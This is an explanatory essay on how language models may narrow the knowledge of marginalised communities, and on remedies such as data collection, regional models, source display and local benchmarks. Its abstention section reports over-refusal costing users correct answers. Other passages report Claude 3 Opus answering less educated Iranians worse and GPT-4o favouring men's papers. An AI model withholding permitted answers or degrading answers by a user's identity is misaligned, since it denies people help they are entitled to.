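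The toy model also discards all the old text after each round, which doesn't happen on the web. If each round instead adds a batch of new text as large as the original corpus, and people mirror the corpus, the minority share falls to 17.9%, 16.5% and 15.6% in successive rounds. The share still never levels off, but once it is small, each further halving takes about ten times as much text.

All these numbers are invented, and the same arithmetic applies to a false rumour, whose loss few people would regret. The calculation is useful mainly for showing what evidence to look for, namely whether people keep contributing things they didn't get from a language model.

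### When models learn from models

Researchers have studied the first route most. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) made the term "model collapse" famous. In one experiment, a small language model was tuned on Wikipedia text, and each later model was tuned on the previous one's output. After nine generations, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Models first lose the rare cases, and later their output barely resembles the original text.

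Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that the worst results come from an unrealistic set-up, in which each model learns only from its predecessor's output. When new text accumulates alongside the old, theory and experiments suggest that a model's average error doesn't grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues also found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains some of the disagreement. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that collapse persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero, but Schaeffer and colleagues read one of its definitions as counting any increase in error. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse under standard assumptions, even as the real share shrinks towards zero, but it also constructs artificial cases where collapse is very fast.

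AI-written text will therefore probably not ruin future models, but average error is a poor guide to what happens to minority accounts. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect models to lose some rare data, and they warn that the harm often falls on particular groups.

Facts about a small village could disappear from training data immediately while the average hardly changed. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a mathematical model in which each generation of data is a random sample of the previous one, the same size as the original corpus. With a corpus the size of the web, developers could train trillions of language models before noticing the start of total collapse. Yet a fact that appears in only one document has a 37% chance of being left out of the first sample. If it appears in five, the chance is 0.7%. Keeping the old pages prevents this kind of loss, although a document that is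 the only source for a fact still becomes a smaller part of a growing corpus.

The number of different models may matter too. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, then trained them for ten rounds on their pooled output. A single model did best at first because it had all the text. Averaged over the ten rounds, four models did best, while sixteen started badly but improved. With only one or two models, performance declined more steeply when the models were larger.

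*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that a few widely used models concentrate authority over which knowledge spreads, often in private companies. Hodel and West's result adds to this concern, but they tested models with about 125 to 350 million weights, far smaller than any current chatbot. They also divided the text at random and measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia. A group of models could do well on that measure and still lose the flood story if Wikipedia never included it.

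### When people stop adding to what everyone knows

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, is more concerned with people than with models. He defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for. An answer can contribute to this without being false. In his example, reported by The Decoder, a user asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy".

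In Peterson's simulation, 25 people repeatedly choose whether to pay for a sample from the full range of knowledge, buy a cheaper AI sample that leaves out the extremes, or learn nothing. The most recent 100 samples make up public knowledge. Peterson measures its distance from the truth on a scale from 0, for a perfect match, to 1, for no overlap. With no discount on AI samples, the distance is 0.09 after nine generations. With a 20% discount it is 0.22, which he reports as 2.3 times further. With a 50% discount it is 0.40, which he reports as 3.2 times further, though the distances imply more than 4.

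These results depend on two assumptions. The first is how much the AI samples leave out. By default, they omit everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over 40% of cases. When Peterson let AI cover everything within two standard deviations, the harm was minimal. The second assumption is that each new generation takes existing public knowledge to be all there is to know. Without it, public knowledge still loses its extremes, but the loss doesn't get worse over time. The toy model's result also depends on this second assumption.

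Peterson's simulated people can also correct the problem by seeking out more rare knowledge if they quickly notice that it has become valuable. They do this because the simulation rewards anyone who brings public knowledge closer to the truth. A village association gets no such reward for writing about a flood, so the correction would be weaker for the communities that need it most.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of why people might stop contributing to shared knowledge. In the model, someone who works out what to do in her own situation also adds a little to what her community knows, but if an AI agent tells her what to do, she adds nothing. The MIT Stone Center explains that, in this model, moderately accurate AI can be a net benefit, while very accurate AI does more harm than good. If general knowledge falls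 below a threshold, people have less reason to learn, and knowledge and effort decline together.

If this is right, making answers more reliable could worsen the second feedback route. But *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that the result depends on how much people reduce their effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues didn't measure. It also objects to their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. That objection is strong for subjects like mathematics but weaker for a village's memories, which no model can supply unless a villager tells someone.

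People may also react when a copied answer fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues based on Rogers' paradox. The paradox is that easy copying need not make a population better off, because fewer people then check whether the copied knowledge still works. Adding an AI that everyone could copy didn't remove the paradox, but letting people override the AI and learn for themselves after a failure did. A farmer whose crop dies has an obvious reason to do this, but a student who believes the market story does not, because nothing in her life goes wrong as a result.

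The fall in Google's search traffic to publishers suggests that readers are leaving some sources. It doesn't show that writers in marginalised communities have stopped writing as a result, and many of them never had much search traffic to lose.

### Are the answers getting narrower?

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers have become less varied. They put 200 kinds of request, such as writing an essay, about each of 155 topics to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

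Their measure, Hill-Shannon diversity, is the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the actual mixture. It equals exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of claim i. Two accounts score 2 when their shares are equal, 1.65 at 80% and 20%, and 1.35 at 91% and 9%, which is roughly where the toy model ends up after three rounds of mirroring.

Diversity mostly rose from one generation of models to the next, except in Qwen. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains. This counts against the simple prediction that models must become narrower as the web fills with their output. A set of up to 40 web pages from a Google search was still at least 18.7% more diverse than the best model, GPT-5. But few people read 40 pages on a topic, and someone who opens only the first link may see a narrower account than someone who asks a chatbot.

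The measure also doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones. Small models scored higher than large ones, and Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat themselves. Small models may also score higher because they make more mistakes, since every new mistake counts as a new claim. Pan and colleagues, who counted only documented answers, found that larger models gave more complete accounts.

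The results by country are less encouraging than the overall trend. Giving the models search results increased diversity most for general topics and for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The researchers ran the searches from the United States, and the gain was larger for countries whose search results were more varied. They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The models reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the eight countries, and the local ones significantly more for none. All the requests were in English, so this doesn't show what a user would get by asking in the local language. The study covered only topics with a reasonably good English Wikipedia article, which excludes places like the hill village.

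So models can offer a wider range of claims overall while still describing other countries mostly as English speakers describe them.

### Writing and citing with a model's help

In the toy model, mirroring can happen when people write with a language model as well as when they read its output. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025), 118 people in India and the United States wrote on subjects such as food and festivals, some with autocomplete suggestions. The suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) found that essays became more alike when people wrote with a model tuned on human feedback, but not significantly so with an untuned one. Tuning may therefore matter as much as the training text.

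Both experiments show only what happens while people use the tool. The minority account would disappear, as in the first row of the table, only if people also carried the model's patterns into what they write without it, or used it for nearly everything.

Counting machine-written pages would underestimate how much text draws on language models. *RAG Collapse* (2026) studies a chatbot that retrieves documents a model wrote from the chatbot's own earlier answers, and finds that its responses narrow. It points out that a person can have a similar effect by asking ChatGPT for the best films and then writing an article based on the answer. Software that detects AI-written text would correctly classify that article as human-written. If 60% of new text took its account from models in this way and the rest stayed independent, the minority share in the toy model would settle at about 8.5% instead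 of 15%.

Small preferences in citation could also accumulate. In He's experiment, GPT-4o slightly favored men's papers when men were the majority. That preference would lower women's share of a single list by only about one percentage point. If researchers took all their references from such lists, and each round's choices became the next round's candidates, women's share would fall from 20% to about 12% after ten rounds. Researchers find papers in many other ways, so the actual decline would be slower. The experiment also does not show that authors whom a model leaves out later lose citations.

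### The case for loosening

Some communities' knowledge was already hard to find before chatbots, but the feedback argument tends to compare chatbots with a world in which all of it is easy to find. Publishers put research behind paywalls and publish it mostly in English. Wikipedia has few articles in African languages. Search engines return foreign pages to people in poor countries, which may be long, expensive to load and written for a different audience. A chatbot can translate a page, explain it to a 12-year-old and answer a follow-up question. The southern students whom Olaniyan and colleagues interviewed used chatbots to get at research they couldn't afford.

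Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, provide the best evidence for this case. They analysed 40,350 messages that 469 teachers and head teachers in Sierra Leone sent over 17 months to a WhatsApp chatbot running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2020 only 8% of the country's secondary schools had internet access. Of the teachers surveyed, 3% searched the web daily for help with teaching, while 91% used WhatsApp every day. Users mostly asked the chatbot for facts or explanations of concepts.

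The researchers sent a sample of the same questions to Google's Sierra Leonean site through a connection in Freetown and compared the results.

| | Chatbot reply | Search result |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 156 words | 3,311 words |
| Data needed to load it | 0.8 KB | 2,499 KB |
| Cost per thousand in 2024 | $0.30 | $2.41 |
| Raters found inaccurate information | 10% | 31% |

Only 2.2% of the search results came from Sierra Leonean web addresses. Björkegren and colleagues classified 86% as American, but the true figure is lower because they counted every .com and .org address as American. The education ministry's site did have local lesson plans, but nearly all were PDFs laid out for printing, some over a hundred pages long. The web that the chatbot replaced for these teachers therefore offered little local material in a convenient form.

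The cost advantage is convincing and was growing quickly, since a thousand AI replies had cost $30.70 in early 2022. The accuracy comparison is weaker. The raters were 25 teachers from around the world, and each search result they saw was one page picked at random from the top five, although people normally compare several. For confidentiality, the researchers also removed questions that named people, places or organisations in Sierra Leone, which a model is most likely to get wrong, but these were only three of the roughly 110 questions they drew. Teachers mostly asked about things that are the same everywhere, and on such questions a model can be very useful even in a country it has little information about.

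Björkegren and colleagues add that the teachers they studied spoke English and were used to judging whether information was true. The few with a bachelor's degree used the chatbot more than twice as much as the others, although the difference was not statistically significant.

### How everyone can gain while the gap widens

Pupils in Sierra Leone have also benefited from a chatbot. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Port Loko District. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. Pupils worked in pairs, teachers planned and led the lessons, and Gemini mostly asked guiding questions instead of giving solutions.

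Over eight weeks, scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The report equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That figure is so large because pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations in a year, by the same reckoning. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. An outside company set the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. But the Gemini classes also got computers or tablets and a new lesson format, which may explain some of the gain.

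Stronger pupils gained more. The trial's estimates imply these gains over ordinary lessons, in standard deviations:

| Pupil's mathematics score before the trial | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.25 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.45 |

On these estimates, all three pupils learn more than they would have without Gemini, but the gap between the strongest and the weakest grows by 0.39. The weakest pupil still has good reason to want the lessons. But she may lose out if she and the strongest pupil are competing for one scholarship, because it is awarded by rank.

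Not everyone in the trial gained. The estimated effect was about +0.35 in grade 8, but in grade 7 the Gemini classes did slightly worse than the others (−0.08). Only 16 of the classrooms were in grade 7, so a few unusual classes could explain this. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) of Google DeepMind describes the achievement gap as a challenge and writes that a majority of pupils benefited, which is more accurate than saying that all did. The technical report suggests that weak reading may have held some pupils back, but reading scores didn't predict who gained.

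Results elsewhere vary. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Kenya in which AI advice helped the more successful entrepreneurs most, and several studies in rich countries in which less skilled workers gained most. A chatbot could also widen the gap between pupils in a Sierra Leonean classroom while narrowing the gap between Sierra Leone and richer countries. The gap between countries would narrow only if pupils in richer countries gained less from the same technology, which a trial in one country can't show.

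### Readers and authors

These studies treat people in Sierra Leone as seekers of knowledge, whereas the feedback argument is mostly about people as sources of it. McKenna and Tshuma draw on Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, who describes an old division of labour in which African researchers act as "hunter-gatherers of raw data" while researchers in Europe and North America turn the data into theory. Better access to finished theories doesn't change that division by itself, since a pupil in Port Loko can catch up in algebra without anyone elsewhere learning more from Sierra Leoneans.

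But access can help people become authors. Some teachers in Björkegren and colleagues' study asked the chatbot for stories set in Sierra Leone because the web had none that suited their classes. A teacher who hands out such a story unchanged gives her pupils a model's idea of their own country, but if she corrects it from her own experience and shares it, she adds local material that later readers and models can use.

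Help with English can also either loosen or entrench hierarchies. It can get a researcher's work into a journal that would have rejected it for its grammar, bringing a new account to readers who would never have seen it. But it can also change her meaning. Dhiraj Singha could easily see that ChatGPT had given him the wrong surname, but an author may be less likely to notice when a model replaces an unusual claim with a more common one while improving the English.

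## What would reduce the gaps, and at what cost?

Remedies can change the data a model learns from, the model itself, the form of its answers or the tests that developers use. The evidence is strongest for collecting more data, though it mostly concerns speech recognition. Most ideas for redesigning answers are still proposals.

### Collecting speech and text

Masakhane is a network of researchers who build language software for African languages, mostly outside large institutions. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026) describes the network's translation site, Masakhane Web, which runs models that community members trained and collects users' feedback to improve them. According to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), Masakhane's African Languages Hub is collecting data in 50 languages and aims for 500 hours of speech in each.

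A related project, African Next Voices, has gone further with fewer languages. Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025) reports that it released 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* mentions a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, or about $244 per hour of speech. The true cost is probably higher, because the project's leaders Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025) say that Meta also contributed.

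*Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes how language teams wrote questions directly in seven languages, speakers recorded their answers at home, and annotators transcribed them. The South African researchers then trained Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on different amounts of this data. The table gives the word error rates, meaning the number of wrong, missing and added words per 100 words in the correct transcript.

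| Language | 50 hours | 150 hours | 250 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa | 39.6% | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| Zulu | 31.7% | 23.0% | 22.8% |
| Tsonga | 24.6% | 17.4% | 12.7% |
| Venda | 17.6% | 13.9% | 14.0% |

The first 100 extra hours of recordings helped every language, but the next 100 made a large difference only to Tsonga. *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025) likewise found that Kinyarwanda improved most in the first 200 hours. At $244 an hour, 200 hours would cost about $49,000, so a usable speech recogniser may be affordable even for a fairly small language. However, the South African test probably overstates the effect of the data itself, because Whisper went through each set of recordings once, so a larger set also meant more training.

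Better speech recognition would let people who can't write ask a chatbot questions and make it cheaper to transcribe an elder's account of a village flood. But a model can transcribe Xhosa perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about Xhosa history.

A dataset can also leave out some people who speak the language. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) reports that the project's Bambara recordings come mostly from southern Mali, near the capital. The researchers limited the range of accents to make training simpler, and security and cultural constraints kept them from balancing the numbers of men and women.

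The quality of training text can matter more than its quantity. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) further trained two sizes of the same model on African languages. Adding a large, noisy collection of translated sentences helped the smaller model slightly and made the larger one worse.

Community data collection also depends on unpaid work, which may not be enough to get a language included. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) reports that the Senegalese group GalsenAI got Wolof added to the list of languages for Aya, a multilingual project of the company Cohere. The volunteers couldn't gather enough data in time, so the developers trained the Aya models without Wolof. Asking people to repair their own exclusion for free can itself be a wrong, which Quaresmini and colleagues list among epistemic injustices under Berenstain's term "epistemic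 exploitation".

### Building regional models

Regional developers usually take a model whose weights anyone can download and continue training it on local text. For example, version 4 of AI Singapore's SEA-LION includes a model based on Google's Gemma. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), this model was trained further on about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages.

*DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared this model with its Gemma base and with newer commercial models. These are the models' average scores, out of 100, in eight low-resource Southeast Asian languages.

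| Model | Mathematics | Science | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 71.5 | 73.9 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 83.8 | 71.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.8 | 83.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.4 | 82.6 | 80.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 96.4 | 86.1 | 81.7 |

The extra training seems to have achieved almost nothing, although only four of the eight languages (Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Malay) were among the 11 it covered. Luna's low reading score comes largely from paraphrasing when the test required an exact quotation.

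Han and colleagues work at Google, whose model ranked first. Translators produced the questions from English or Indonesian, so the results show how well a model handles a school problem in Khmer rather than its knowledge of Cambodia. The commercial models have nearly closed the gap on such problems. Gemini lost only 2.8 points in mathematics between English and the low-resource languages, while SEA-LION lost 12.2.

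The latest SEA-LION gained much more over its starting point. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that further training raised the larger of two NVIDIA models from 49.3 to 63.4 on a collection of Southeast Asian tests. The first stage took 32 processors about 187 hours, or roughly 6,000 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that is about $18,000, not counting the second stage, the data, the staff or NVIDIA's original training.

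Building on someone else's model is cheap, but the new model inherits the old one's flaws. SEA-LION's developers kept NVIDIA's tokeniser, which in their analysis of the smaller model split Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as their own earlier tokeniser did. In the second stage of training, a stronger model scored SEA-LION's answers word by word, which may also have pushed SEA-LION towards the kinds of answers that model scores highly. The developers had no dedicated Filipino data, so any improvement in Filipino had to come from training on other languages.

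Latam-GPT follows the same approach in Latin America. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) describes it as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained on another 300 billion tokens in Spanish, Portuguese and English, a significant portion of them from the region. The paper also tests PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, and finds it no better on questions about Latin American culture than medium-sized general models such as GPT-4.1-mini. When asked in Spanish, GPT-4.1-mini scored 81.5% on questions about Latin America and 88.0% on questions about Spain. Both scores were about 3 points lower in English, the opposite of what Tanwar and colleagues found for most languages.

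Where general models are weak, specialist ones can still outperform them. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) compared speech recognisers on unscripted recordings in 14 African languages. Sahara-v2, a regional model, had an average word error rate of 23.8%, against 32.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, although Gemini did better in Amharic, Hausa, Luganda and Zulu. The researchers work for the company that makes Sahara. To find faulty recordings, they checked clips that their best-performing model had transcribed badly. People listened to the clips before removing any, but if that model was Sahara, this process could still have improved its score.

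Regional models can be worth building for independence as well as accuracy. A health ministry can run an open model on its own computers, correct it, and keep using it when a foreign company changes its prices or withdraws a product. But if the model gives the ministry's staff more wrong answers than a commercial chatbot would, patients bear the consequences.

Kay and colleagues suggest what they call pluralistic alignment, in which a diverse and representative sample of the public would help decide how any model, regional or not, should behave. This could change which answers developers reward, but a representative sample of a large country would include hardly anyone from the hill village.

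### Admitting ignorance

Training a model to abstain reduces wrong answers, but it also reduces correct ones. If abstention explains the whole change from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 in Chen and colleagues' test, users lost about seven correct answers for every ten wrong ones they avoided.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on the stakes. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer does harm *k*. A model that is right with probability *p* should answer only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does nine times as much, as it might with a drug dose, the threshold is 90%. The rule requires a model that accurately estimates how likely it is to be right, and Chen and colleagues found that models often don't.

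Even a well-calibrated model would abstain most often on questions about poorly documented communities. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that occasional abstention and general disclaimers are therefore not enough. A system should tell the user what to do about the limitation, and stand by its warning if the user asks for confirmation. For the village, it might say that it has found only colonial sources and suggest contacting the village association. Karnatak and colleagues offer this as a standard to aim for and haven't tested it.

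Kay and colleagues also recommend that systems use information about a user's identity cautiously or not at all. This should prevent failures like Claude 3 Opus giving worse answers to less educated Iranians. But a chatbot that ignored all such information couldn't simplify an answer for someone who wanted that, and users' spelling and grammar would still affect its answers.

### Showing sources and disagreements

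Ozturkcan proposes four rules for generated answers:

- Each answer links to at least three different sources, with the author, outlet and year visible.
- A panel that users can open shows where quotations begin and end, how the system used each source and how confident the model is.
- The platform pays creators according to how much it uses their work, by a published formula.
- Public audits measure the languages, places and sizes of outlet that the sources come from.

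She allows shorter answers when speed matters, as in an emergency, provided the platform hides no more than it has to. All four rules are untested, and two could work badly for the communities in question.

The three-source rule suits well-documented subjects. If only the village association has written about the flood, an answer that reports it can't meet the rule, while one that repeats the market story can cite three travel sites that copied the same gazetteer. A better rule would require a source for each claim and mark sources that copy one another.

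Payment by use has a similar problem. Suppose a platform shares out $100 million a year, and the association's page contributes one ten-millionth of the material in its answers. The association would receive $10. Kay and colleagues mention paying different rates for different kinds of data. Paying more for rare testimony could help, but it would also give people a reason to invent it.

The panel would be most accurate when the system has retrieved documents, because an answer drawn from what the model learned in training may have no particular page to show. Karnatak and colleagues add that a citation is useful only if readers can check that it supports the specific claim, see why the system chose it, and challenge the answer if the support is missing. Being able to challenge the answer would restore something the villager lost when a chatbot's answer replaced a shared page he could correct.

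A model could also give several accounts when sources differ, though even the best models in Pan and colleagues' test did this only about half the time. But listing several accounts can do harm. If an answer presented a government's denial of a massacre and survivors' accounts as equally well supported, it would discredit the survivors again. To avoid this, the model has to identify who holds each view and describe their evidence, which is harder than listing both.

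### Writing tests locally

Developers need to measure a gap to fix it, and the popular tests mostly miss it. Researchers can help by pooling their work, as 13 research groups did for *La Leaderboard* (2025), combining 66 datasets and testing 50 models. The leaderboard is described as covering the languages of Spain and Latin America, but its datasets are only in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Adding Indigenous languages is among the planned next steps.

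*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) proposes a permanent regional site, LatamBoard, where Latin American researchers would publish tests under open licences. Each test would have a label for its task, subject and language variety, because Chilean Spanish differs from Colombian.

Outsiders can easily check open tests, but the questions can end up in training data, and a model may then score well by reproducing answers from that data. For this reason, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues keep 5% of their recordings private.

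Money is a relatively small obstacle. Han and colleagues report paying $0.16 a word to translate their mathematics problems. At an assumed 50 words each, 250 problems would cost $2,000 per language. Questions about local matters cost more because someone has to find and verify the facts.

Affected groups could also help design the tests. In an audit proposed by Kay and colleagues, members of a group first describe common stories that discredit them. Researchers then write prompts that might draw those stories out of a model, and the same people judge the answers. Researchers could also search training data for the sites that spread such stories. The audit would test for testimonial injustice much more directly than accuracy scores do, but Kay and colleagues only sketch it, and they acknowledge that participatory methods are not widely established in the AI industry.

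### Putting a number on inequality

Once testers have a score for each community, they need a way to compare the whole set. Quaresmini and colleagues borrow indices that economists use for income. The best known is the Gini index, the average difference between every pair of values (including each value with itself) divided by twice the mean:

G = (Σᵢ Σⱼ |vᵢ − vⱼ|) / (2N²v̄)

Here vᵢ is the score of community i, N is the number of communities and v̄ is their mean score. The index is 0 when all scores are equal and rises as they become more unequal.

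Suppose a model correctly answers 90%, 80%, 50% and 30% of questions about four communities. The differences between the six pairs add up to 210, and counting each pair in both directions gives 420. The mean is 62.5, so G = 420 / (2 × 16 × 62.5) = 0.21. The table adds two more invented models.

| Model | Correct answers about the four communities | Gini of correct answers | Gini of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
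| First | 90%, 80%, 50%, 30% | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Second, with every error rate halved | 95%, 90%, 75%, 65% | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Third | 30%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 0 | 0 |

The second model is better for everyone, but whether it is more equal depends on whether the tester counts correct answers or errors. The Gini index for correct answers falls by more than half, while the index for errors doesn't change, because the fourth community still gets seven times as many errors as the first. The third model is perfectly equal but useless. A tester should therefore report the scores beside any index and explain why the index uses correct answers or errors.

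Different indices also detect different problems. Quaresmini and colleagues simulated a platform with 100 users in two groups. Boosting a random half of the users made attention more unequal overall, as measured by the Gini index, than boosting one of the groups did. But boosting one group separated the two groups much more, which the dissimilarity index detected. An auditor who used only the Gini index could have judged the discriminatory policy milder.

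They haven't applied the indices to a real language model, and they consider choosing what to measure the main difficulty. A score for correct answers is a proxy for how well a model serves a community, and it misses novelists the model never mentions. Improving one measure can also worsen another. Espín-Noboa and Méndez found that asking for more diverse lists of physicists produced more names they couldn't verify.

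### When inclusion is the wrong

All these remedies are based on the assumption that people want models to contain more information about them. Some communities have good reasons not to want this, because a company may profit from their stories, or a model may reveal knowledge that custom restricts to certain people or seasons.

In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of spoken Māori from volunteers and used them to build its own speech recogniser. It has refused to sell the recordings or release them openly. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and permits uses that benefit Māori. When OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on web audio that included Māori, in 2022, people at Te Hiku objected that outsiders had taken the language without asking the people it belonged to.

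This is a case of Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves, their lands and their cultures. Under the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, this requires collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The CARE principles were a response to earlier principles for making data easy to find and reuse, which did not cover who would gain from the reuse.

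African Next Voices faced the same problem. Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues paid their speakers, obtained written consent and chose the CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone use the recordings commercially if they give credit. They also ask users not to clone the speakers' voices, but that request may be hard to enforce under such a permissive licence. They acknowledge that standard open licences can weaken a community's control, and describe two alternatives. The Nwulite Obodo licence sets different terms for users in Africa and other developing countries than for everyone else. The Esethu licence reinvests licensing income in new data and local jobs.

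Stricter licences have drawbacks too, since lawyers have to write and enforce them, and a company may choose a language with fewer conditions. Open release can bring results quickly. For example, *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which presents Meta's speech recogniser for over 1,600 languages, describes African Next Voices as one of the efforts that supply partner data.

Staying out of training data altogether is harder still. A website's owner can ask crawlers not to copy its pages, but crawlers can ignore the request, other sites may hold copies, and developers can't reliably remove one story from a model they have trained. Consent is also usually individual. A man can agree to the use of his voice but may have no right to give away a ceremony that belongs to his clan. If his relatives disagree about whether to publish it, an outside developer is poorly qualified to decide who speaks for the clan.

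Researchers should also account for communities' refusal to share knowledge when they count gaps. If a community keeps a ceremony private and a model declines to describe it, a test that marks this as a missing answer will lower the model's score for an appropriate response.

### Who can require change

Governments have influence as customers. A July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, models should acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which would help poorly documented communities. But the order also classes diversity, equity and inclusion as ideological dogma, so a supplier might think it risky to deliberately include accounts from a wider range of people. A health ministry elsewhere could require a low rate of medical errors in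 each language its patients speak. Suppliers would have a strong incentive to comply if the ministry bought enough, though a small country's ministry may not.

Regulators can require disclosure. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template includes a description of the data's languages and a list of the largest 10% of the web domains crawled. The list could show how much a developer relied on a few large sites, but the village association's page would almost certainly be too small to appear on it.

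The Act also requires data for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to be sufficiently representative of the people concerned. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these rules. The rules don't generally apply when someone looks up a fact with a chatbot, and the Act doesn't require equal accuracy in different languages.

Funders have probably done the most so far. Much of the money for African speech data comes from the Gates Foundation and US technology companies, including Meta, Google and Microsoft. These grants have produced datasets, but the companies stand to gain from the recordings, and a foundation can change its priorities. Public money would make a project less dependent on these funders, though a government may neglect the languages of minorities it distrusts.

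International bodies can set expectations but can't enforce them. The United Nations' 2007 declaration on Indigenous peoples recognises their right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics supports linguistic diversity. Neither document is binding. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue whose subjects include AI's cultural and linguistic effects. Countries without a large AI company can raise the problem there, but they can't use the dialogue to make a developer test its model in a language such as Twi.
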